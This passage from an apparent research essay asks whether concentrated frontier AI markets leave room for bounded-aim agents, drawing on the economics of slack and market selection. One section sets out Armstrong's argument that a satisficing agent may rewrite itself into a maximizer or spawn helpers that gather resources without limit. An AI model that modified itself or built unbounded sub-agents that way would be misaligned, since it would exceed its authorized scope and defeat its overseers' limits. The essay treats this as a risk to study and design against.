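# Market concentration among frontier AI developers and the room it leaves for bounded-aim designs

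## Bounded-aim designs and why competition might remove them

A bounded-aim design is an AI system built to stop at a set level, scope or time instead of pushing its objective as far as it can. AI safety researchers have proposed several such designs, mostly to avoid the extreme behavior that can come from maximizing a badly specified goal. Almost nobody has directly studied whether a company could afford to sell one.

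Suppose one company sells a purchasing agent that finds a supplier who meets the customer's price and quality requirements, places the order and stops. A rival sells an agent at the same subscription price that bargains with forty more suppliers and cuts the bill by another 3%. If customers notice the saving and leave, the first company has to drop the limit or lose its business, but it can keep the limit if they don't notice, don't care or can't easily switch. Only a handful of companies are frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, and economists have long argued that firms facing weak competition can survive without maximizing profit. A frontier developer might therefore be able to sell the agent that stops, even if it is somewhat worse.

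### What a bounded aim looks like

The oldest version is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for aiming for an acceptable result rather than the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a foraging animal, which needs enough energy to survive the night, not the most it could find. A satisficing purchasing agent would accept any quote below, say, €10 a unit. In the paper's model, exploration never settles if the threshold is too high, so an agent with an unreachable threshold would keep searching despite its nominal bound.

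An agent told to get at least ten apples also succeeds if it gets a thousand, because a threshold sets no upper limit. Aspiration-based designs avoid this by specifying which outcomes are acceptable, which can mean a single target value. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most one euro each. With o oranges, a apples and a total cost of c euros, the acceptable set is every combination where o and a are at least zero, o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10. The agent uses a model of its environment to work out which expected totals it can still reach from each situation. At every step it picks actions, sometimes at random between several, that keep the expected total inside the acceptable set, and it then carries an adjusted set forward to the next step.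 The algorithm guarantees an acceptable expected total if the task is feasible and the model is right, but individual outcomes can still miss the target, since an equal chance of getting no apples or twenty also averages ten.

The third example limits the task, the budget and the time, and it comes from a frontier developer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agent and its user to agree on a scope for what the agent may do on its own. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money and access it may use, and when it must ask the user. It must also include a shutdown timer, after which the agent does nothing until someone confirms a new scope. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before it books anything. Such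 a scope limits what the agent may use but not how hard it tries within those limits, so it could still search for the best possible itinerary until the 24 hours ran out. OpenAI also concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the document. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described agents that fill in details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

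Proponents mostly want these designs because of specification gaming, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers never intended, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. Dima and colleagues add that when many policies can satisfy a goal, the designer can choose the more conservative ones. With a maximizer, the designer can only choose between policies that tie exactly for the best score. OpenAI says it uses scopes to prevent costly misunderstandings and surprises.

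### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer, an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches some threshold, may not remain one. A maximizer of the same utility function always picks the option with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes picks another. Replacing the satisficer with a maximizer therefore yields at least as much expected utility by the satisficer's own measure. Becoming a maximizer is then one way for a satisficer that can rewrite itself to reach its threshold, and it may well be the easiest way if the alternative is to work out a complicated plan.

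A commenter on the post gave an example. A satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and it gets ten if it turns them down. The satisficer knows it would take the nine, so its expected winnings are 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximizer would hold out for ten, so its expected winnings are 9. The satisficer can reach its threshold in expectation only by rewriting itself before the toss so that it would turn down the nine.

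The strength of the objection depends on what "satisficer" means. Armstrong put the threshold on expected utility. If the agent's utility instead stops rising at nine paperclips, it can expect 8.5 whether or not it rewrites itself as a maximizer, so it has nothing to gain from the rewrite. If overshooting counts as failure, as another commenter proposed, the agent would prefer not to become a paperclip maximizer. Armstrong replied that both kinds of agent are already maximizers, only of a bounded function, and that the remaining dispute was about words. He seems right about that, but the choice between versions still matters to someone choosing a design, and targets with a ceiling seem to withstand this particular argument better than bare thresholds do.

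Even under the changed definition, a satisficer could still build a helper that gathers resources without limit, and the helper might carry on after the satisficer has finished. Under OpenAI's rules, an agent may not modify itself or create sub-agents without explicit authorization, and any sub-agents must work under the same scope.

A customer who wants more than a bounded agent delivers can loosen its bound by restarting it with a higher threshold or a larger budget each time it stops. The customer then gives up less by choosing a bounded agent, but the bound loses much of its purpose. A developer that sells bounded agents therefore has to decide whether to let customers lift the bound, which affects both how safe the product is and how well it sells.

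### Three ways to fall behind

An AI system can lose to its rivals on performance, cost or timing, and Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, defines competitiveness separately for each. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives sooner or not much later. How much each matters depends on the contest. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, projects race to build a system that rapidly improves itself, and a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it needs 100 days longer. In another, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, so dates hardly matter and the best combination of performance and cost wins.

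Kokotajlo also rated a design similar to bounded aims, systems that deliberately avoid having a big impact on the world. He thought they would do well on cost and fairly well on date. On performance, he expected them to be competitive in the gradual economic scenario but to fail as advisers to world leaders in a struggle for control, where advice is worthless unless it has an impact. Selling software agents to businesses looks more like the economic scenario, which is mildly encouraging. However, he called these ratings "hot takes", and they aren't based on measurements.

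A bounded agent might even cost less to run, because an agent that keeps checking and searching after the job is done uses extra computing power. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) proposes to measure this waste by dividing what an agent spent by the least it could have spent on the task. The saving depends on the agent recognizing when it has done enough, and a developer that has to train this skill before launch may ship later.

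A bounded-aim system's survival depends most on the performance gap, which is how much less a buyer values it than the best unbounded rival at the same price. Lower quality widens the gap directly, and a late release widens it because the product then faces a newer rival. Higher running costs reduce the developer's margin but do not widen the gap, because the comparison holds the price fixed.

### Three routes by which competition acts

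Market selection is the process by which less profitable firms or products lose share, money or owners and disappear. It is strong when a developer quickly loses a lot of share or profit for a given performance gap. People who worry that competition will remove the limits on AI systems often have several different processes in mind, and a concentrated market may not weaken all of them.

The simplest way is exit, when a firm with the worse product runs out of money and closes, or another firm buys it. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, described the whole economy as a mechanism that selects among firms in this way, whatever their managers intend. A firm can survive this selection without maximizing its profits. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote Alchian's line that "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success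 and viability."

Managers can also change their plans before any customer has left, because they fear losing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes developers who value safety but believe that slower development or deployment would put them at a disadvantage. Their expectations about rivals are enough to make them release earlier and evaluate less. Because they act on these beliefs, they could drop a bounded design even if it performs as well as the alternatives. According to the same paper, the outcome is not fixed, since liability, coordination between firms and the benefits of reliable systems can all change it.

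Finally, Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects companies with less capable AI designs to copy more capable ones, and offers web browsers as a parallel. Microsoft's monopoly protected Internet Explorer for a time, partly by preventing users from removing it, but the browser grew slow and incompatible, and people stopped using it. By the time Microsoft ended support for it in 2022, the company had a newer browser, Edge, which ran on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Microsoft had plenty of room to survive with an inferior browser, but the design still disappeared. A bounded-aim design could disappear in the same way even if its developer survives.

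Economists had long known that firms in more competitive markets tend to be more productive, but they disagreed about why. In *Why Is Productivity Correlated With Competition?*, Backus (2020) tested whether competition makes each ready-mix concrete plant better, for example by reducing managerial slack, or drives the unproductive plants out. Three statistical methods gave no sign that competitive markets shifted more demand to productive plants or drove out more of the weak ones. Instead, measured productivity seemed to respond to competition directly. Concrete plants sell a nearly uniform product and AI developers don't, so the result applies only loosely to AI. If AI were similar, though, a lack of bankruptcies among frontier developers would be poor evidence that bounded designs are safe from competition, because competitive pressure would already have changed the firms from within.

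### The argument, and what it leaves out

The case for room can be set out in four steps:

1. Few companies can develop AI models at the frontier.
2. With so few rivals, selection is weak, and a developer whose product is somewhat worse loses little share or profit, or loses it slowly.
3. Weak selection gives the developer slack, the margin by which a firm can fall short of its best possible performance and still survive.
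4. A developer with slack has room to sell bounded-aim systems, even at some performance gap.

The second step may not follow from the first, since two or three rivals can compete harder than twenty. The problem with the fourth step is that slack permits a bounded design but gives no one a reason to build it. A company can use that slack for higher salaries, lower prices, riskier research or a faster race to the next model. The argument also needs the premise that someone who controls the slack wants to use it for bounded aims.

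That premise is doubtful. In a February 2026 forum discussion, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, the original poster said that current models behave like satisficers, in that they finish a task and stop. One reply attributed this mostly to limited capability, which would make it accidental and temporary. Another expected people to deliberately build AI systems that they can tell to take open-ended actions and make things great. If that is right, some developers will set out to build AI without bounds, and slack will help them do it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists motives that could push developers the same way, including profit, national security, a flattering self-image and the desire for power. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that consumers and regulators also influence which models people use,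 ban or copy, so demand for bounds could also come from outside the company.

The other large unknown is how much worse bounded systems would perform. Hendrycks reasons that an agent that follows the rule "never break the law" will generally do worse than one that follows "don't get caught breaking the law", because the second agent has more options. Armstrong's comparison of satisficers and maximizers has the same form. Extra options can't hurt an agent that uses them well, so both arguments give a reason to expect some gap in raw performance, but they don't show how large it would be. Kokotajlo thought the gains from cutting ethical corners might plausibly be small, in which case only extremely intense competition on cost and performance would be a worry.

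Buyers' habits could either protect bounded-aim designs or help remove them. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) observes that service contracts commonly specify a minimum level of performance, well below the best the provider could theoretically achieve. A customer who buys on those terms may put little value on anything above the minimum. But OpenAI, which gives the businesses that build on its models wide latitude to restrict them, trusts that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". OpenAI offers no figures to support this expectation about its customers.

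The gap almost certainly differs between buyers and tasks. It may be close to zero for booking a hotel, but it could be very large for trading securities or searching for a new drug, where a slightly better result can be worth a lot of money. It could also be negative. A hospital or a bank might pay extra for an agent that reliably stops where it should, and a developer serving such a customer would need no slack to sell one. How large a positive gap a developer could survive depends on its costs and margins, and can be estimated without knowing the actual gap.

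## How weak competition lets firms survive without maximizing

Economists began to argue about whether competition forces firms to maximize profit after surveys suggested that many firms don't try to. In the late 1930s, a research group at Oxford found that businesses often set prices by adding a routine margin to their full costs, without working out which price would earn the most. The economist Roy Harrod replied in 1939 that some business procedures would still replace others because they gave better results, much as mutations spread in nature. HET Website's *The Maximization Debates* traces the later debate. If Harrod was right, a developer's reasons for selling bounded-aim systems hardly matter, because the systems that earn more will survive.

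### Positive profit is enough

Alchian's argument does not depend on firms' motives. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, even though none of them planned their route. Firms need revenue above their costs just as these travelers need gas, so a profitable firm can survive even if it could have earned three times as much profit.

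Alchian's test is stricter than it sounds, because whether a firm makes a profit depends on its rivals. He compares the market to a race in which the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". If every frontier developer sold bounded-aim systems, none would lose customers to the others because of the bounds. If one developer sold unbounded systems, the others would lose customers to it. When there are only a few developers, only a few decisions determine whether they all sell bounded-aim systems.

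He also warned against reading too much into survival, using a thought experiment by the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once the loser of the first toss has drawn level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. So if one developer sold bounded agents for years and prospered, that would be weak evidence that bounds are viable unless we also knew how many others had tried and failed.

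Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, quote his claim that a business whose behavior fits profit maximization will prosper and expand, while any other will shrink unless outsiders keep supplying it with money. Friedman inferred that economists may treat firms as maximizers, since the survivors will behave like maximizers. That inference requires more than Alchian's argument provides, because some firms must already be maximizing and their success must shrink the others. According to the HET Website, Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that prices themselves result from what firms do, so firms with the "wrong" routines could keep making profits. Friedman's exception for outside funding also covers a developer that lives on its investors' money.

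### What firms do with protection from rivals

John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." The last bit of profit usually takes the most effort and worry to get, and a monopolist can survive without it. Economists now use "quiet life" for the hypothesis that firms with more market power operate less efficiently.

In 1966 Harvey Leibenstein named the resulting waste X-inefficiency, the gap between what a firm gets from its inputs and what it could get. Maudos and Fernández de Guevara's *The cost of market power in banking* measures it by comparing a bank's costs with those of the best-run bank producing the same output under the same conditions.

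Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) treats a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others, each of whom must get enough to stay. Organizational slack is whatever the members receive beyond that minimum. It builds up in good years, and the company can cut it in bad ones. In their account, firms also aim for acceptable levels of profit and sales, which makes the firm itself a kind of satisficer.

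This account helps classify a bounded-aim design. Suppose a developer keeps its agents bounded because its researchers like working on such systems. If the researchers would stay anyway, the lost revenue is slack, and the company can recover it in a bad year by dropping the bounds. If they would leave for a rival, the lost revenue is part of the cost of keeping them, and dropping the bounds could cost the company more than the revenue it recovers.

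### How rivals put pressure on managers

A manager can enjoy a quiet life only if the owners don't notice or don't mind. *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (Hart 1983) describes one way competition can make slack harder to hide. Suppose a product costs €10 to make and sells for €12. If one firm's cost falls to €8 and the price doesn't change, its manager can waste €2 a unit and still report the old profit. But if every firm's cost falls to €8, the profit-maximizing firms expand and push the price down, say to €10, and the manager can no longer waste anything and still report the old profit.

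Hart's mechanism depends on firms' costs moving together, and AI developers' costs plausibly do, because cheaper chips and published methods are available to all of them. If its rivals passed the same savings on to customers, a developer could not count on falling computing costs to pay for a bounded product.

Owners can also judge a manager by comparing the firm's results with those of its rivals. Farrell's short, unfinished 1983 paper *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor* shows with a numerical example that a monopoly can waste a great deal because its owners cannot set top managers against each other in a tournament. Without a comparison, owners can't tell whether bad results reflect bad luck or a lazy manager. Two or three rivals selling similar models to the same customers would give owners a fairly good comparison, so concentration may barely weaken this check on managers until only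 one developer is left.

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, cite Klaus Schmidt's 1997 model, in which managers work harder under competition because they fear that the firm will go bankrupt. They add that customers switch more readily when competition is tough, so cutting costs wins more business. But competition also shrinks profit margins, so a manager whose pay depends on profit earns less for the same effort and may work less hard. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether competition raises or lowers effort. Scharfstein (1988) reached the opposite result from Hart's by changing the assumptions about what managers want, and concluded that economists did not yet understand how competition affects incentives.

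Newer models that allow firms to enter and leave the market tend to find that competition raises effort. Bloom and Van Reenen's explanation is that only larger firms can survive on thinner margins, and a larger firm gains more from a small saving on each unit because it sells more units. This complicates the argument that market concentration leaves room for bounded-aim designs. A frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users would have the same reason to remove a small flaw in its product, so it might drop a bound that inconveniences each customer only slightly, even if nothing threatened its survival.

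### Growth out of earnings

Friedman's argument can be made precise by assuming that firms grow only by reinvesting what they earn. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, built such a model to find out when maximizers win. Each firm has one owner, who collects the revenue at the end of each period, spends some of it and uses the rest to buy inputs for the next. There is no bank or stock market. Some firms choose the most profitable production plan they can afford, and others follow different rules. The owners forecast prices correctly.

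Two numbers decide who survives. One is the return r, the revenue a firm earns per euro of inputs. The other is the owner's discount factor β, the weight between zero and one that the owner puts on consumption one period later. Take a profit-maximizing firm h and another firm k, and work out the ratio

β_k r_k / (β_h r_h)

for every period. If the product of these ratios over time tends to zero, firm k's share of all business capital tends to zero as well. (This assumes that k's returns don't rise as it invests more.)

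Suppose a maximizer earns €1.12 per euro of inputs and another firm earns €1.08. In Blume and Easley's worked examples, equally patient owners reinvest the same fraction of their revenue, so the weaker firm would shrink by about 3.6% per period relative to the maximizer and halve in relative size in about 19 periods. In this model, a smaller persistent gap in returns would slow the decline but not stop it, as long as the owners are equally patient and the gap doesn't close as the weaker firm shrinks.

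The result can reverse if the less profitable firm's owner is more patient. If the maximizer's owner has a β of 0.90 and the other owner has one of 0.95, the maximizer's capital grows by a factor of 0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008 per period and the other firm's by 0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026, so the less profitable firm eventually takes over. A developer whose owners take little money out could survive with a lower return in the same way.

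Selection also fails when each of two firms is the only maker of its product and the owners are equally patient. Neither firm can disappear, whatever rule it follows, because the price of its product would rise without limit as supply fell toward zero. This would protect a bounded-aim system only if enough buyers saw no close substitute for it among unbounded systems.

Even when every firm is a maximizer, competition can drive out the efficient ones. In one of Blume and Easley's simulations, firms 1 and 2 each specialize in one of two goods, while firms 3 and 4 produce mixtures of the two less efficiently. Buyers want the goods in nearly fixed proportions. When firm 1 grows, it floods the market with its good, the price collapses and it takes a heavy loss. The same then happens to firm 2. If buyers are rigid enough about the proportions, both efficient firms vanish and the inefficient ones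 remain, presumably because a mixed output suffers less from the price swings. An efficient newcomer to such a market could start with a third of all business capital and still lose it. AI systems aren't obviously bought in such fixed proportions, so this result is more a warning about the general theory than a reason to expect bounded designs to survive.

Frontier developers also raise outside money, and Blume and Easley's second model adds investors who can fund any firm. If all the investors forecast correctly, none of them ever funds a firm that doesn't maximize, so selection has no such firms to eliminate. If they disagree, an inefficient firm survives as long as the investors who believe in it have money. In one example, a stubborn investor always puts an eighth of his wealth into a technology that produces a fifth less than an available alternative, while the other investor holds forecasts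 that would be right if everyone shared them. The stubborn investor loses out in the long run only if the other starts with more than 99.9% of the wealth.

In Blume and Easley's examples, an investor who can also predict everyone else's mistakes drives out any equally patient investor who backs only non-maximizing firms. They consider it unreasonable to assume that investors with such foresight exist, and they conclude that capital markets support Friedman's argument even less well than retained earnings do. A developer's survival may therefore depend as much on its investors as on its rivals.

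### Luck, dividends and survival

Blume and Easley's models leave out luck. Dutta and Radner added it and found that a firm that maximizes profit is certain to fail.

Dutta and Radner model a firm that holds a reserve of capital. Random earnings add to the reserve or reduce it, with a yearly average of m and a variance of s. The owner can pay money out at any time but can't put any back, and the firm fails when the reserve reaches zero. "Profit" means the expected total payouts, with later payouts discounted at the market interest rate. They count payouts rather than earnings because an owner who maximized discounted earnings would never pay the investors anything.

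An extra euro in the reserve helps protect the firm against a run of losses, which is worth a lot when the reserve is nearly empty and less as it fills up. If the firm pays that euro out to an investor instead, it is worth exactly one euro. The two values are equal at some level of the reserve, which Dutta and Radner call b*. A maximizing owner pays out nothing while the reserve is below b* and pays out any excess above it.

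The reserve therefore never grows beyond b*, however long the firm has prospered. Each time it reaches b*, there is some chance that a string of losses will empty it before it returns to that level. If that chance were 1%, the firm would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 such cycles and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The firm is sure to fail eventually, and the average time to failure is finite. The same holds if the owner can choose how risky the business is. The best policy is then to limit risk when the reserve is almost empty and to seek the highest average earnings when it is near b*, even at high risk.

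An owner who pays out less can do better at surviving. Suppose the firm starts with a reserve of y and pays out a constant amount w each year, which is less than its average earnings m. Its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s).

For example, a firm that earns €10 million in an average year, with a standard deviation of €10 million, has a 98% chance of surviving forever if it starts with €100 million in reserve and pays out €8 million a year. The reserve grows by an average of €2 million a year, so the risk of failure falls over time.

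A firm can hoard cash and still attract investors if it gives them the market return. That return only has to be high enough to attract the money that firms want, and some firms could pay more. In Dutta and Radner's example, the owner of such a firm runs it like a maximizer, gives investors the market return, and leaves in the firm the money he would have taken for himself. If the firm outlives the point where a maximizer would have failed, it switches to a modest constant payout. Investors do no worse than the market return, and the firm gains a chance of lasting forever. As new firms keep arriving, the long-lived ones accumulate while the maximizers fail, so the maximizers' share of surviving firms tends to zero.

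The result depends on several assumptions. Refinancing a failing firm has to be costly, or investors could rescue the maximizer every time. The result also assumes that rivals can't copy the most productive technology instantly and without limit. If they could, no profit-seeking investor would fund a firm that didn't maximize, but the result holds if there is any delay in copying, however short. Dutta and Radner leave out takeovers, although a company with large cash reserves is an attractive target. They also leave out competition for customers, though their preliminary work suggested that it guarantees neither the survival of maximizers nor their failure.

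This doesn't show that a frontier developer is safer if it doesn't maximize. The theorem gives no date for the maximizer's failure, which could be centuries away. The surviving firm in the model also has the same business opportunities as the maximizer and differs mainly in what it pays out, whereas a developer with a bounded product would probably earn less. Suppose the bound lowers average earnings in the example above from €10 million to €9 million. The chance of surviving forever falls from 98% to 86%, and it returns to 98% if the owners cut their payout from €8 million to €7 million. If average earnings fall to €8 million and the payout doesn't change, the firm is sure to fail. So owners can make up for the lost earnings by taking smaller dividends, but only while the business still earns something on average.

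### Slack in real firms

Bloom and Van Reenen wanted to know why so many badly managed firms exist. Their interviewers asked managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany about 18 practices, such as how the firm tracks performance and whom it promotes, and scored each practice from 1 to 5. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive.

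Scores were also higher where competition was tougher, whether Bloom and Van Reenen measured it by imports, industry profit margins or the number of competitors that managers reported. Firms with five or more competitors scored 0.14 points higher on a standardized scale than firms with one to four, after adjusting for country, industry, size and other differences. Very low average scores, of two or less, were more common among firms that reported few or no competitors or whose founding family had passed control to the eldest son (9.7%) than among the rest (2.9%).

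These are correlations, and Bloom and Van Reenen couldn't identify the mechanism. Managers in competitive industries didn't work significantly longer hours. Management scores varied somewhat less in those industries, as one would expect if the worst firms had closed, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many badly run firms had survived long enough to be in the sample, and they were more common where competition was weak.

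Banks offer a more direct test of the quiet life, because many sell similar services in separate local markets. Berger and Hannan (1994), in *The Efficiency Cost of Market Power in the Banking Industry*, studied banks that held over two-thirds of US banking assets. They reasoned that in a concentrated market, prices above the competitive level give a bank a "cushion" that lets its costs rise without forcing it out of the industry. Banks in more concentrated markets were significantly less cost-efficient, after adjusting for region, regulation, size and corporate governance. When they extrapolated this to the whole industry, the waste was several times society's loss from the high prices themselves.

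European data point the other way. Maudos and Fernández de Guevara used 29,744 observations of banks in the 15 countries then in the European Union, from 1993 to 2002. They argued that a concentrated market can still be competitive, so they measured each bank's market power by its Lerner index, the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of the price. Banks with more market power were more cost-efficient, and they rejected the quiet life hypothesis. However, low costs raise an efficient bank's Lerner index if prices stay the same. The correlation could partly mean that efficiency produces high margins, in which case it would be weak evidence of how managers behave when protected from rivals.

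Koetter, Kolari and Spierdijk (2012), in *Enjoying the quiet life under deregulation?*, addressed another weakness of the index. A bank that uses its market power to avoid effort gives up profit, so its margin understates its power. They adjusted the index for this and studied a large sample of US commercial banks using instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating cause from effect. They rejected the quiet-life hypothesis, that market power makes firms slack, for costs but found support for it in profits. These banks seem to have controlled their costs while earning less than they could have, which resembles the situation of a developer with a bounded product more than plain waste does. Eggoh and others studied 63 West African banks from 2004 to 2016 and found that market power lowered cost efficiency. The bank studies make it plausible that market power leads to slack, but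 the results depend heavily on the country and on how one measures market power and efficiency.

Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, used a cleaner source of variation, the business combination laws passed by many US states. These laws make hostile takeovers harder and so give managers more opportunity for slack. After the laws passed, operating performance dropped significantly in industries with little competition and did not change significantly in competitive ones. To explain the drop, they examined input costs, wages and overheads, and found support for the "quiet life" hypothesis that managers use slack to avoid effort.

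I find this the most persuasive of the tests, since few managers choose when their state changes its takeover law.

It also suggests that product competition and the threat of a takeover can substitute for each other. A developer with weak rivals may still have little slack if its owners can easily replace its managers.

### Comfort compared with restraint

None of these studies examines a firm that deliberately held its product back while its rivals did not. They mostly measure poor management, high costs and forgone profit. A bounded-aim design differs from these in ways that affect how well the evidence applies to it.

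Customers rarely see a company's waste. A borrower doesn't know whether a bank is overstaffed, and the price cushion that Berger and Hannan describe covers the cost of the extra staff. But a performance gap is part of the product, so customers may notice it and leave. A developer could cut its price to keep them, giving up margin as the inefficient banks did. The evidence on slack is therefore most relevant to a developer that can compensate its customers for the gap, or whose customers don't mind it.

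Waste is also hard to get rid of. Bloom and Van Reenen point out that better management costs money and takes effort from the managers who would have to introduce it, which helps explain why bad practices last. A bound may be much easier to remove, especially if the developer only has to change a budget or a stopping rule. Inertia would then do little to preserve a bounded design. But a manager who wants a quiet life might prefer bounded agents if unbounded ones cause more accidents, complaints and lawsuits.

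Managers use some slack deliberately. Maudos and Fernández de Guevara note that managers with market power may pursue a bigger company, a larger staff or peaceful relations with workers at the expense of efficiency. These aims mostly benefit people inside the firm. Much of the benefit of a safer AI system would go to outsiders, so managers have less reason to use slack for safety unless they or the owners personally care about it.

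Family firms are the closest example of owners who care about something besides profit. Bloom and Van Reenen suggest that a family may accept a lower return because it values running the company that bears its name. Firms run by an eldest son scored 0.32 points lower on the standardized management scale than other firms, after adjusting for other differences. These firms were also somewhat more common where managers reported fewer competitors, which fits the idea that owners indulge their own preferences more when competition is weak. However, the links with two other measures of competition, imports and industry profit margins, were not statistically significant after the full set of adjustments. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the family wants control and bad management is presumably an unwanted side effect. A founder who insisted on bounded systems would be deliberately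 choosing a weaker product, and would have to repeat that choice each time a rival released something better.

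## How large a performance gap a developer could survive

The break-even gap is the largest performance gap at which a developer still covers its costs. It depends on how steeply profit falls as the product gets worse and how much of that profit must cover fixed costs. The number of rivals is a poor predictor of either.

### Why counting firms doesn't measure selection

Economists usually summarize concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly, 0.33 for three equal firms and 0.10 for ten. A high value does not necessarily mean that competition, and therefore selection, is weak.

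Boone, van Ours and van der Wiel (2007), in *How (not) to measure competition*, ran a simulation in which that reading fails. They drew random production costs for 110 firms and worked out which could enter a market at a profit. Then they made the products closer substitutes, so that buyers switched more readily. The least efficient firms could no longer cover their fixed costs, so the number of active firms fell from 101 to 74 and the efficient firms gained share. The Herfindahl index rose from 0.010 to 0.014, although competition had become tougher. A market with few developers may likewise be concentrated because tough competition has already driven out the less efficient ones.

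A market with many firms can still be highly concentrated. In the model of *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms*, products differ in quality, and the number of firms rises without limit as the market grows. The largest firm still ends up with about 58% of the market, and the four largest together with 99%.

### The Boone indicator

Boone and his co-authors prefer to measure how hard a market punishes inefficiency. Their measure is the percentage by which a firm's profit falls when its marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) rises by 1%. Economists call it the Boone indicator, after Boone (2008), in *A New Way to Measure Competition*. To estimate it, they compare the firms in a market and fit the line

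ln(profit) = α − β ln(marginal cost),

where β is the indicator. Even a monopolist has a positive β. If a 1% price increase costs it 3% of its sales, its β is 2. In *Competition* (2008), Boone checked nine different ways of modeling tougher competition. In all of them, an efficient firm's profit rose relative to a less efficient firm's, while the Herfindahl index and the average profit margin could move either way.

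Across about 250 Dutch markets between 1993 and 2002, the average β was 7, and in one market it reached 39. Boone and his co-authors treated firms with 50 or more employees as separate markets from smaller firms in the same industry. The large firms' markets were more concentrated, yet inefficiency reduced profits more in them. Boone and his co-authors suggest this is because large firms compete nationally and small ones locally. Frontier developers sell worldwide, so by that reasoning their small number offers little reassurance that a less efficient developer could survive.

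The indicator concerns costs, but a performance gap works in a similar way. If customers want a €1 discount before they accept a bounded agent, the developer is in the same position as if each sale cost it €1 more. Suppose β is 7 and fixed costs take 80% of the developer's profit. It can then survive a cost disadvantage of about 3%. If fixed costs take only 30%, it can survive about 19%. With a β of 39, these figures fall to about 0.6% and 3%. An average over Dutch industries is a rough guide to AI, but the calculation shows roughly how much the answer can vary.

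### The replicator equation

The Boone indicator describes profit at one moment. For the way shares change over time, economists borrow the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

ds/dt = s (f − f̄).

Here s is a firm's or product's market share, f is its fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness in the market, weighted by share. A firm or product gains share when its fitness is above average and loses share when it is below. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives the equation for two kinds of trading behavior by assuming only that each kind's capital grows in proportion to its performance. Because no trader has to optimize, the equation is a natural way to formalize Alchian's argument.

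With only two types of product, bounded and unbounded, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_B − f_U),

where x is the share of bounded systems. Suppose bounded systems start with 30% of the market and sales of them grow 10 percentage points a year more slowly. Their share falls to about 21% after five years and 14% after ten. As in Blume and Easley's model, the share heads toward zero as long as the disadvantage stays constant.

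The disadvantage may not stay constant. In the trading model, the fitness of one behavior relative to the other falls linearly as it becomes more common, and both survive if relative fitness crosses zero at a share between 0 and 100%. Something similar could happen if some customers prefer bounded agents. Suppose bounded systems have an advantage of 6 points a year when they are very rare, and lose 2 points of it for every 10% of the market they gain. Their share then settles at 30%.

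*Fashion, fads and the popularity of choices* (2016) adds a time scale. The paper defines a product's fitness as the probability that people adopt it minus the probability that they scrap it, and divides this difference by a turnover time. The same preference for the better product therefore shifts market share faster when customers replace products more often. By this logic, a performance gap would reduce a developer's share sooner if its customers pay month by month than if they have signed for three years.

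The equation's weak point is "fitness". *Levels of structural change* (2020) notes that fitness is an abstract quantity that stands for success in gaining share. This makes the claim that fitter firms grow true by definition, so it can be tested only if fitness is identified with something else, usually productivity.

### How strongly ordinary industries select

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues ran that test in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), using data on 36,144 manufacturers with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly for the years 2000 to 2007. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average produced more than three times as much value per worker as a firm one standard deviation below it. If markets selected strongly on productivity, differences that large should have moved a lot of business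 from less productive firms to more productive ones.

Shifts in employment toward more productive firms contributed little to productivity growth. Dosi and his co-authors first split each industry's growth into improvement inside firms and these shifts between firms. In the median industry, the shifts accounted for 10% of the growth in France, 9% in the United States and 6% in Britain. In Germany the figure was −1%, so workers had moved very slightly toward less productive firms. High-tech industries generally followed the same pattern, although in computers and electronics the figure was 51% in Britain, compared with −3% in Germany.

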